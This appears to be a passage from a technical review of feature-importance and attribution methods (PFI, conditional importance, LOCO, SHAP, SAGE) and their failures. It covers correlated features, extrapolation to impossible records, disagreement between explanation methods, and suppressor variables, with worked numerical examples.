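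They recommend choosing a measure by its purpose. The measure that gives 0.36 suits an analyst who wants a small, accurate set of features, because it excludes any contribution that the other features can replace. It is unsuitable for showing experts every influential feature, because two strongly correlated features would both score close to zero. PFI is acceptable for that purpose if the model has no interactions, since it then equals twice the variance that the feature contributes to the predictions.

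### Impossible records

All these scores are exact because the model f = income is right for every combination of income and rent. A model trained on data is reliable only near the combinations in its training data. Income and rent differ by more than 1.9 for about 0.27% of the real borrowers in the example, but for 18% of cases after shuffling. The PFI score of a trained model therefore depends partly on extrapolation, meaning the model's behaviour where it had no training data.

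Shuffling correlated features can create impossible records as well as unusual ones. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that if a model uses sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

They used simulations to measure how correlation distorts PFI rankings, and later published the results in a revised paper with Siyu Zhou. Each dataset had 2,000 cases and ten features, and the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients from 0 to 1.5. Only the first two features were correlated, with a correlation of 0.9. PFI should rank the first five equally, and for linear regression it did. For random forests and neural networks, it ranked the correlated pair above the three independent features with the same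 coefficient, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. When all the features were independent, PFI ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model.

In another version, Hooker and Mentch lowered the pair's coefficients to 0.8. In small samples, any correlation caused the pair to be ranked above features with a coefficient of 1. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

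To find the cause, they trained random forests on two features much like income and rent, of which only the first affected the outcome. Where there was training data, the forests largely ignored the second feature. But no training case combined, say, a high income with a low rent. A tree still has to put such a case in some leaf, and the training cases in that leaf may have high incomes and high rents, or low incomes and low rents. Changing the rent can change the leaf and therefore the prediction, so an irrelevant feature gets a positive score. The neural networks had a different problem. When trained on similar data, they made similar predictions near the data but very different ones far from it.

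Both features in the first simulation affected the outcome, so this mechanism doesn't explain why they scored too high. Hooker and Mentch suggest that two features that rise together produce a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often.

Linear regression avoids the problem only if it has no interaction terms. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston house prices. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. Always predicting the average price would give an error of only 84.3, the variance of the prices. When they allowed only plausible replacement values, the error rose by about 0.72.

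SHAP with marginal draws has the same weakness. For one record in these data, with a price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), the property-tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. The calculation included a predicted price of about −1,000. Extrapolation distorted the scores of a random forest much less, because its predictions are averages of training prices and so stay within their range.

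### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers disagree about whether rent should score 0 or 0.4. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes the best case for 0. It distinguishes a borrower's actual income and rent from the numbers entered into the model. However income and rent are related in the world, a clerk can enter a different rent and leave the income alone. The entered numbers cause the output, and marginal draws compute the average effect of setting some of them. This argument needs no assumptions about causes outside the computer. Conditional draws mix the effect of an input with the information it carries about the others.

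Their example is a model that uses only the first of two binary features, which always have the same value. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25, although the model never uses the second. As with the two-feature tree of Létoffé and colleagues, this doesn't violate Shapley's dummy axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore proposed a stricter axiom, under which a feature must score zero if changing it never changes the model's output.

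*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also shows that conditional values are very sensitive to sparse data. Suppose an analyst estimates the conditional averages directly from the records, and no two borrowers have exactly the same rent. The only record that matches the rent of the borrower in the example is then her own. Knowing the rent appears to reveal the whole prediction, so income and rent score 0.5 each. A file number in place of the rent would also score 0.5.

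On the other side, *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that marginal values give too much weight to a model's algebra and too little to the statistics of the data. An extreme case makes the objection clear. If income and rent always had the same value, the following three models would make identical predictions for every borrower who could exist:

| Model | Marginal SHAP values at (1, 1) | Conditional SHAP values at (1, 1) |
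|---|---|---|
| income | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| rent | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 100 × income − 99 × rent | 100 and −99 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The marginal values differ only because the models make different predictions for borrowers who can't exist. These differences are of no use to someone studying borrowers, but they might be useful to an engineer, because a data-entry error in one column would distort the third model's predictions far more than the first's.

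Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the application. In their example of when to be true to the model, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

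This result was nearly certain in advance. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the output falls when the feature takes its average value, so the test favors marginal values by design. It is still the right test for this applicant, because if she were told that her rent contributed 0.4 to her score and moved somewhere cheaper, the prediction wouldn't change.

Chen and colleagues illustrate being true to the data with an example from cancer research. They used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them, then fitted a lasso regression to predict it. A lasso tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values still gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped.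 Marginal values also spread the credit when they switched to an elastic net, a regression that tends to keep correlated features together. A researcher can therefore deal with correlation through the choice of model instead of the attribution method.

Conditional values can also give credit to a feature that isn't in the model. Chen and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received a share of the credit. They suggest using this effect to detect whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers left out. But adding body mass index also lowered the other features' shares, even though the model hadn't changed, so anyone who publishes conditional values should list the features included in the calculation.

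The dispute continues. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which an unused feature scores as high as a used one, and concedes that this can feel unnatural. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. For explaining a decision, Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument, provided the model predicts sensibly for unusual combinations of feature values, which the Boston example shows needs checking.

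### A test with fifty features

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested how well attribution methods recover a known ranking of features. They simulated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in the first dataset and correlated in the second. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median size of about 0.20, and a few were stronger, as is typical of credit data. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

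They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They analyzed each model with SHAP, LIME, PFI and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. They then compared the resulting rankings of the top ten features with the ranking of the true coefficients, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

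The rank agreement was close to 1 when features were independent, but the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest coefficients fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect moved up. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods are unreliable under realistic conditions.

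The true coefficients aren't the right target for every measure. Income and rent have true coefficients of 1 and 0, yet their conditional SHAP values of 0.6 and 0.4 are correct for what conditional SHAP measures. Likewise, LOCO should rank a feature that others can replace below an independent feature with the same coefficient.

Even PFI and marginal SHAP scores should be judged against the fitted model, not the equation that generated the data. If a random forest splits on rent where it could have split on income, a high score for rent describes the forest correctly, but the experiment can't distinguish that score from a misleading one. Linear regression offers the cleanest check, because PFI and marginal SHAP then rank equally variable features by the size of their fitted coefficients, whatever the correlations. With 50,000 rows and mostly weak correlations, the fitted coefficients should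 be close to the true ones unless the noise is heavy. Poor agreement for linear regression would therefore reflect the set-up of the simulation more than the attribution methods.

The results do support the narrower warning that a person who trains one model and reads its feature ranking as a list of what drives the outcome can be badly wrong, even when most correlations are weak.

### Replacing values plausibly

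The most direct remedy for extrapolation is to draw replacement values that fit the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues do this with a restricted form of shuffling:

1. Convert each feature to a normal scale according to the ranks of its values.
2. Predict the feature of interest from the other features.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

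For the borrowers, this keeps the 0.8r and shuffles only the part of income that rent doesn't predict, which gives the CFI score of 0.72. The new values follow the right distribution if the features are jointly normal after the first step. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation. Restricted shuffling lowers the correct score for each correlated feature in it from 0.167 to 0.033. The estimates for linear regression and neural networks nearly matched this, while those for random forests varied more.

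They also tried knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. Statisticians developed them to limit false discoveries in feature selection. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. This condition is stricter than CFI's, but knockoffs that meet it can still differ in how closely they follow the original features. In the running example, a common construction produces a knockoff that has a correlation of 0.6 with income, and income scores 0.80 instead of 0.72. The gap can be much larger in real data. The zoning feature in the Boston regression scored 54 with knockoffs and 0.72 with restricted shuffling, so at least one of the two methods must still have produced implausible records.

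Retraining avoids artificial records. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, retraining without a feature, retraining with its column shuffled, and conditional draws all ranked the features in the same order. They also compared ordinary PFI with retraining on a shuffled column for a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under PFI and low after retraining. The data also record how warm it feels, which a retrained forest can use instead of temperature, so the difference doesn't prove extrapolation.

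For random forests, Bénard and colleagues found a way to estimate the LOCO score without retraining. Their method, Sobol-MDA, sends each case down both branches wherever a tree splits on the left-out feature. It then averages the outcomes of the training cases that reach all the same leaves. Its computing time doesn't grow with the number of features, whereas retraining time grows with the square of that number.

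All these remedies also change what is being measured. For example, replacing PFI with CFI to avoid impossible records lowers income's importance score from 2 to 0.72, although the model depends on income as much as before.

### Scoring groups of features

Grouping treats correlated features as one. If income and rent form a group, the group's SHAP value at (1, 1) is 1 with either kind of draw, because no other feature is left to condition on. Shuffling the two columns together keeps each borrower's income with their rent, so it creates no impossible pairs. According to Hooker and Mentch, the most reliable way to detect shared information is to remove pairs of features together and then retrain. The LOCO scores of income and rent are 0.36 and 0, but removing both raises the loss by 1.

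Cickovic and Serafino also recommend reporting scores for groups of features, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status. They warn that defining the groups can become its own research task when many features are correlated. A group score also can't show which member the model uses, which matters if the law forbids using one of them.

Du and colleagues offer a way to share credit within a group. Their disentangled importance converts the correlated features into independent ones, scores these, and passes the scores back. In the running example, two independent features z₁ and z₂, each with a variance of 1, can reproduce the pair:

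income = 0.894z₁ + 0.447z₂

rent = 0.447z₁ + 0.894z₂

The squares of the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so z₁ accounts for 0.8 of the variance in the predictions and z₂ for 0.2. Dividing these shares between the features in the same proportions gives income 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and rent 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. These are also the conditional SAGE scores, and the two methods always agree for two standardised normal features and a correct linear model. Disentangling is faster because it needs neither retraining nor a separate calculation for every coalition.

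Du and colleagues applied the method to 611 HIV samples with 832 features in 14 groups to find what makes the virus resistant to an antibody. The groups describing the antibody's binding site and the sugars attached near it scored highest. An earlier analysis with a different measure had pointed to the same biology.

The scores depend on how the analyst constructs the independent features. As the correlation between income and rent approaches 1, the construction above gives each a score approaching 0.5. For two identical features, Du and colleagues use a different construction, which would give income and rent a score of 1 each, for a total of twice the variance to be shared. They acknowledge this dependence and advise analysts to report their choices. They also caution that a high score doesn't mean the model needs the feature. In one of their simulations, a feature received credit because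 it was related to the square of the only useful feature, although it couldn't reduce the squared error alone or alongside that feature.

### Testing whether a permutation score is reliable

The remedies take more work than PFI, so a quick test of whether they are needed would be useful. Foote and Krizanc (2025) propose one for random forests in *TRIP*. Before training, the analyst adds a column of random numbers, which is independent of the other features. After training, the analyst shuffles a feature and measures the average distance between each altered case and the training cases in the same leaves. If these distances are larger than those after shuffling the random column, the forest is extrapolating. A small p-value means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

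In a simulation with two features correlated at 0.75, the p-values for that pair were about 0.0001, while the median p-value for each independent feature was above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of a random angle, which are uncorrelated. In another simulation with blocks of correlated features, PFI ranked the two independent features last and CFI ranked them first. The test identified the correlated features. Features correlated at only 0.25 had intermediate p-values and barely inflated scores.

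The test stops working when there are many features, because distances between cases then become similar whatever the analyst shuffles. Foote and Krizanc therefore combine the features into a few summary variables first. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate-cancer study to seven such variables. Three of the seven still showed some sign of extrapolation, but the evidence was weak because the test set had only 34 patients.

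Income has a PFI of 2 and a CFI of 0.72 even when the model is right everywhere, so a gap between the two isn't evidence of extrapolation. Foote and Krizanc, however, treat CFI as the correct score and any excess of PFI over it as inflation. The distances show only that shuffled cases lie far from the training data, and a forest may still predict well there. A small p-value is a good reason to compute a second measure, but it doesn't show that the PFI score is wrong.

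## Why do measures of the same kind disagree?

Two contribution-based measures can rank the features of the same prediction differently, even though neither uses the true outcomes. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often this happens and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several attribution methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they often find that the methods disagree.

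All but one of the 25 thought the sizes of scores from different methods could not be compared, so they compared rankings and signs instead. Krishna and colleagues based six metrics on these comparisons. Suppose explanation A of a loan decision ranks the features in the order debt, income, age and job tenure, while explanation B ranks them debt, age, job tenure and income. The two explanations give debt opposite signs but agree on the other signs. The first four metrics below use each explanation's top three features, and the last two use all four features.

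| Metric | What it measures | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings | 0.4 |
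| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 4/6 |

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and three simpler gradient methods: the gradient itself, the gradient multiplied by the feature's value (gradient × input), and the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the case (SmoothGrad). The data were records of 4,937 criminal defendants (seven features each) and 1,000 German loan applicants (20 features each), along with news sentences and photographs.

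For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Agreement was generally lower for the loan applicants. For the news sentences, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For the photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of an image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

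Scores on some of these metrics need to be compared with chance. For the defendants, feature agreement compared the top five of seven features in each ranking. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random rankings would score 0.71 on average.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations. When they saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7% of the time. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Fourteen had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these 14, seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a metric such as fidelity to the model. The paper's widely quoted finding that 86% had no principled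 approach therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Choosing between conflicting explanations by intuition is risky. One interviewee would trust a loan denial if the explanation showed that a past bankruptcy contributed to it, but not if it showed that the bankruptcy made denial less likely. If the model had learned to favour bankrupt applicants, someone using this rule would reject the explanation that revealed the fault.

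### Different quantities under one name

On tabular data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, repeated the comparison on the defendants' data and also found low agreement. They argue that the methods disagree mainly because they measure different quantities, not because some explain the model better than others.

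They illustrate this with a simulated outcome that is a sum of separate effects. Two of the features, X₁ and X₂, both have a coefficient of 1, but X₁ averages 0 and X₂ averages 2. Take a case with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2. For a model that has learned the outcome perfectly, three measures give different results, all of them correct. The gradient is 1 for both features. Gradient × input gives 1 and 2, so X₂ ranks first. Integrated gradients with the average case as the baseline gives 1 and 0, so X₂ ranks last.

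In a linear model, changing the baseline shifts a feature's scores by the same amount in every case. The feature's old and new scores therefore have a correlation of 1 across cases, but the order of the features within a single case can change. This fits Koenen and Wright's finding that, apart from the plain gradient methods, the methods' scores for a given feature correlated strongly across defendants, even where the feature rankings for individual defendants differed.

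### Three choices behind a score

Fumagalli and colleagues describe a measure by three choices the analyst makes: how to remove features, what to explain, and how much of each interaction to credit to a feature. The analyst can explain one prediction, the variance of the predictions, or the risk (the model's expected loss).

As in the Shapley formula, v(S) is the worth of a set of features S. The interaction between two features is whatever they add together beyond what each adds alone:

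v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

A feature's score is its effect alone plus a fraction of each interaction it takes part in. The fraction is 0 if the measure compares the feature alone with no features. It is 1 if the measure compares all the features with all but this one. Under Shapley's rule, it is 1/k for an interaction among k features.

In the coin-toss example, where f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab and a = b = 1, feature a alone adds 3.5 and its interaction with b adds 22 − 18 − 17 + 14.5 = 1.5. The score of a is 3.5 if it includes none of the interaction, 4.25 if it includes half and 5 if it includes all. The table lists the three choices that define each main measure and the resulting score of a.

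| Measure | Removal | What it explains | Interactions credited | Score of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred partial dependence | Marginal | One prediction | None | 3.5 |
| SHAP | Baseline, marginal or conditional | One prediction | A share | 4.25 |
| Prediction difference | Conditional | One prediction | All | 5 |
| First-order Sobol index | Marginal | Variance | None | 12.25 |
| Shapley effects | Marginal or conditional | Variance | A share | 13.375 |
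| Total Sobol index | Marginal | Variance | All | 14.5 |
| SAGE | Marginal or conditional | Risk | A share | 13.375 |
| PFI | Marginal | Risk | All | 29 |
| CFI | Conditional | Risk | All | 29 |
| LOCO | Retraining | Risk | All | 14.5 |

(The Sobol figures are amounts of variance, before division by the total.)

PFI and CFI don't quite fit the framework of Fumagalli and colleagues, who define both by the loss of the average prediction after removal. That definition would give a score of 14.5, but the usual versions average the losses instead, which gives 29. The order of averaging, which also separates SAGE from XPER, is therefore a fourth choice. LOCO's definition fits the framework, but LOCO requires retraining, which Fumagalli and colleagues mention only as a possible extension.

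The framework only partly covers LIME, because LIME's scores also depend on how it weights the altered cases. Gradient × input can give a feature a score larger than an interaction's entire effect. For the model a²b at (1, 1), the score for a is 2, although the prediction is 1.

How a measure credits interactions between features can change a score's sign as well as its size. Fumagalli and colleagues took a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews and gave it the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" scored negative when its interactions with other words were left out, and positive when it was credited with a share or all of them, because it softens "bad" and strengthens "enjoyable".

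### A feature that scores 0, 3 or 6

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use the framework to find where in the data measures disagree. Their example is the model

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

X₁ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₄ is normally distributed around X₃ with variance 1, so X₃ and X₄ are correlated. All other pairs of features are independent.

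When X₁ = 2, X₂ = 1, X₃ = 1 and X₄ = 2, the model predicts 6 + 1 + 4 = 11, compared with an average prediction of 0. Knowing only that X₁ = 2 doesn't change the expected prediction, because X₂ is as likely to make the first term −6 as 6. X₁ therefore scores 0 under a measure that leaves out interactions, 6 under one that credits it with the full interaction, and 3 under SHAP, which credits it with half. A chart that left out interactions would score X₁ as 0 in every case, although the term 3X₁X₂ accounts for 9 of the 22 units of variance in the predictions.

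The scores of X₄ differ for another reason, which is that X₄ and X₃ are dependent. With no interactions credited, marginal draws give X₄ a score of 2 × 2 = 4. Conditional draws give it about 4.96, because X₄ = 2 also makes X₃ = 1 very likely.

Herbinger and colleagues prove three results about such gaps:

- If two measures differ only in how they credit interactions, the gap between a feature's scores is a weighted sum of the interactions it takes part in. Without interactions, the measures agree.
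- If the features are independent, the average squared gap between single-prediction scores with all and with no interactions credited, added up over the features, equals the sum of the gaps between their total and first-order variance scores.
- If two measures differ only in using marginal or conditional draws, the gap comes entirely from the difference between the two distributions. If the features are independent, it is zero.

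The coin-toss model is a simple check of the second result. The interaction moves each prediction up or down by 1.5, so the squared gap is 2.25 for each feature and 4.5 in total. Feature a has a total variance score of 14.5 and a first-order score of 12.25, a gap of 2.25, and the gap for b is the same.

The first result needs careful interpretation when features are correlated, because conditional draws can make a dependence between features look like an interaction in the model. In the case above, X₄ adds 4.96 when it is the only feature known but only 2 when it comes last, even though the model has no term that combines it with X₃. In a simulation by Fumagalli and colleagues, four features had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and the model used three of them. With conditional draws, all four scored equally high alone, and all scored low when added last. For single predictions, marginal draws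 avoid this confusion because any gap between crediting rules then comes from an interaction in the model.

### Splitting the data into regions

Among cases where X₂ = 1, the model is 3X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄, which has no interactions, so every crediting rule gives X₁ the same score. Among cases where X₃ = 1, X₄ carries no information about X₃, so marginal and conditional draws agree.

| Score in the example case | All cases | Within the region |
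|---|---|---|
| X₁, no interactions credited | 0 | 6 |
| X₁, a share credited (SHAP) | 3 | 6 |
| X₁, all interactions credited | 6 | 6 |
| X₄, marginal draws | 4 | 2 |
| X₄, conditional draws | 4.96 | 2 |

GRANITE finds such regions with a decision tree. At each step, it tries splitting the cases on each feature, recomputes two chosen measures within the resulting parts, and keeps the split that leaves the smallest total gap between them. It stops at a set depth or when a region would have too few cases, and then removes splits that did little to reduce the gap.

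Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012, using ten features for time and weather. The table shows how much of the original gap remained on test data. The ranges cover boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest.

| Gap between measures | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or no interactions credited, single predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
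| All or no interactions credited, risk | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Conditional or marginal draws, single predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Conditional or marginal draws, risk | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

The regions also make sense, because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. A single curve for the hour of the day would average the two patterns and describe neither. The working-day feature mattered only through its interactions, so a first-order score would have missed it. After the early morning, temperature mattered more than the year on days off and less than the year on working days.

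These percentages compare the remaining gap with the original one, not with the size of the scores in each region. Features vary less within a region, which tends to shrink both the scores and the gaps between them, so part of the improvement may be automatic. A regional score also means something different from a score for the whole dataset. In the example, the split raises the SHAP value of X₁ from 3 to 6 and lowers that of X₂ from 3 to 0, because X₂ no longer varies. The regional scores alone don't show that X₂ determines the direction of X₁'s effect, so they have to be reported with the definition of the region.

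The method works best when effects change abruptly. When two continuous features interact as a product, their effects change smoothly, so removing the interaction may take many regions. Herbinger and colleagues suggest leaving pairwise interactions intact in such cases and splitting only to remove more complex ones. In the rental data, this took only one split, between working days and other days, and each group had its own chart of the joint effect of hour and temperature.

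### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey, whose survey includes a reporting checklist, propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and define the features in the same way.
2. Compare their removal rules and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with a much larger computing budget.
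4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps don't explain it.

The first step, choosing which output to explain, can create an interaction. Suppose a lender's model computes the log odds of default as −4 + 2a + 2b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. Changing a from 0 to 1 always adds 2 to the log odds. On the probability scale, the same change adds 0.10 when b = 0 and 0.38 when b = 1. Two analysts who apply the same method to the same model can therefore disagree because one explains log odds and the other explains probabilities.

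The third step detects sampling error. If KernelSHAP ranks income above debt with one random seed and below it with another, sampling error is enough to explain a disagreement with a second method about how those two features rank.

Sarpong and Commey add that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a removal rule, baseline, path and way of altering cases. This is a sensible warning against comparing, say, a gradient with a SHAP value, but it is too strict as a general principle. Marginal and conditional SHAP values use different removal rules, yet the gap between them shows that the model's inputs depend on one another in a way that affects its predictions. If two methods use all the same settings, including how they credit interactions, they estimate the same number, so any remaining gap comes from approximation or a software error and is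 not informative about the model.

It is better to change one setting at a time. If only the way interactions are credited changes, a gap between scores for single predictions under marginal draws shows where features interact. If only the draws change, from marginal to conditional, a gap shows where features are dependent. If only the baseline changes, a gap usually reflects just the new comparison, as with X₂ in Koenen and Wright's example. If several settings change at once, the gap mixes these causes and its size has no clear meaning.

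This is a problem for tools that present disagreement as a warning. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME scores beside the decision rules of a random forest, so that experts can check conflicts against what they know of the subject. It was applied to German loan data and weather data, and three specialists found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions. But the three attribution methods can differ in their removal rules, sampling and weighting of altered cases. An expert in meteorology can judge whether the model's behaviour is plausible, but not whether a conflict comes from the model or from those settings. Users also judge agreement by eye, since the interface doesn't calculate it.

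### Why agreement doesn't show that either method is right

Methods often agree because they do nearly the same calculation. Koenen and Wright note that, for neural networks with the common ReLU activation, gradient × input gives exactly the same scores as the basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer. Agreement between these two methods is therefore no more evidence than either result alone. KernelSHAP is a version of LIME with different weights, which may help explain why the two agree closely on photographs.

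Similar methods also share faults. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed closely on the defendants' data, but neither measures how much a feature contributed to a prediction. In Koenen and Wright's simulation, both gave X₂ a score of about 1 whatever its value. In the two-feature tree of Létoffé and colleagues, two exact SHAP programs with the same removal rule would both give a score of 0 to the feature that determines the prediction. PFI and marginal SHAP can both rate a feature as important because they feed the model the same impossible records.

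Searching for regions where measures agree can itself produce agreement. In a region with only one case, no feature varies, so every measure gives every feature a score of 0. The measures then agree perfectly but reveal nothing about the model, which is one reason GRANITE requires a minimum number of cases in each region (20 by default).

Agreement between two methods is better evidence when only one of them has the suspected flaw. If an analyst suspects that impossible records have inflated a PFI score, a similar ranking from LOCO is reassuring because LOCO never creates such records. A similar ranking from marginal SHAP is not, since marginal SHAP creates them too.

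## Does a high score mean that the feature is related to the outcome?

A feature can be unrelated to the outcome and still score high, even when the model is perfect and the analyst uses held-out data. This happens with suppressor variables, which don't predict the outcome on their own but help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. In an example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to estimate how much of a high reading comes from the disease.

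In a simplified version, y is the severity of the disease and d is the effect of age on blood pressure. They are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model has two features:

x₁ = y + d (blood pressure)

x₂ = d (age)

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly, so its squared error is 0. A model that knows only age can do no better than predict 0 for everyone, with an error of 1. Yet several measures give age a positive score:

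- PFI replaces d with another patient's value d′. The prediction is then wrong by d − d′, which has a variance of 2, so the score is 2.
- CFI redraws d among patients with the same blood pressure. Within such a group, d has a variance of 0.5, so the score is 1.
- LOCO retrains the model on blood pressure alone. The best prediction is then x₁/2, with an error of 0.5, so the score is 0.5.

The marginal SHAP value of age is −x₂, with a mean absolute value of 0.80. Conditional SAGE gives age a score of 0.25. Marginal SAGE and XPER give it 0, but only because adding age raises the loss when blood pressure is absent and lowers it by the same amount when blood pressure is present.

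### Exact scores for a suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar classification problem. The outcome is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, is the outcome plus noise, and the second, x₂, is only noise. The two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier gives x₁ weight α and x₂ weight −αk, where k = cs₁/s₂ and α = 1/√(1 + k²).

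| Method | Score of the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient (LIME is roughly proportional to it) | −αk |
| Marginal SHAP, partial dependence | −αkx₂ |
| Conditional SHAP | ½αc²h(x₁) − ½αkx₂ |
| PFI, squared error | 2α²c²s₁² |
| M-plot: average prediction among cases with the same x₂ | 0 |
| FIRM: standard deviation of that average | 0 |
| Pattern: covariance of x₂ with the prediction | 0 |
| Shapley division of R², using one trained model | 0 |

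Here h(x₁) is the expected noise in x₁, given its value. If c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the gradient ranks the suppressor slightly above the only informative feature. PFI ranks them correctly, with scores of 1.91 for x₁ and 0.51 for x₂.

The methods that give the suppressor a score of zero relate one feature at a time to the prediction or the outcome, so they can miss features that matter only in combination. If the outcome is whether two fair coins differ, a perfect model's average prediction is 0.5 whichever side the first coin shows. The first coin's M-plot is therefore flat, even though the model's predictions depend on both coins.

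*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the Pattern idea to single predictions of non-linear models. Its method transforms the weights from LIME or a similar method to reduce the influence of suppressors. After extensive tuning, it gave fewer false positives than other methods on the XAI-TRIS benchmark.

### False positive or correct report?

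Haufe and colleagues regard a suppressor's score as a false positive. They propose the "statistical association property", under which a feature may have a nonzero score only if it is associated with the outcome. If a measure lacks this property, a doctor who knows that the disease is unrelated to age might reject a perfect model because age scores high. A researcher might report age as a risk factor. An auditor who finds a high score for sex might accuse a model of discrimination when it uses sex only to remove the influence of sex from another feature. In the blood-pressure example, age is one of the model's two inputs, but the predictions equal y and are therefore independent of age.

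There is also a case that the scores are accurate. If a clinic stopped recording age, its error would rise from 0 to 0.5, which is the increase that LOCO measures. Chen and colleagues consider attributions that are true to the model the best choice for most uses. Age is also associated with the outcome once blood pressure is known, because among patients with the same reading, older ones have less severe disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) accepts that suppressors have this conditional association but argues that it can be of little practical interest.

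An example in *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) suggests that a feature unrelated to the outcome can still matter a great deal for predicting it. A patient eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test. Carbohydrates raise the reading but are unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. Under the paper's equations, a reading of 125 implies a 96% chance of diabetes after 20 grams of carbohydrates and a 3% chance after 60 grams, so a doctor should ask about breakfast. High intakes have negative Shapley values, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

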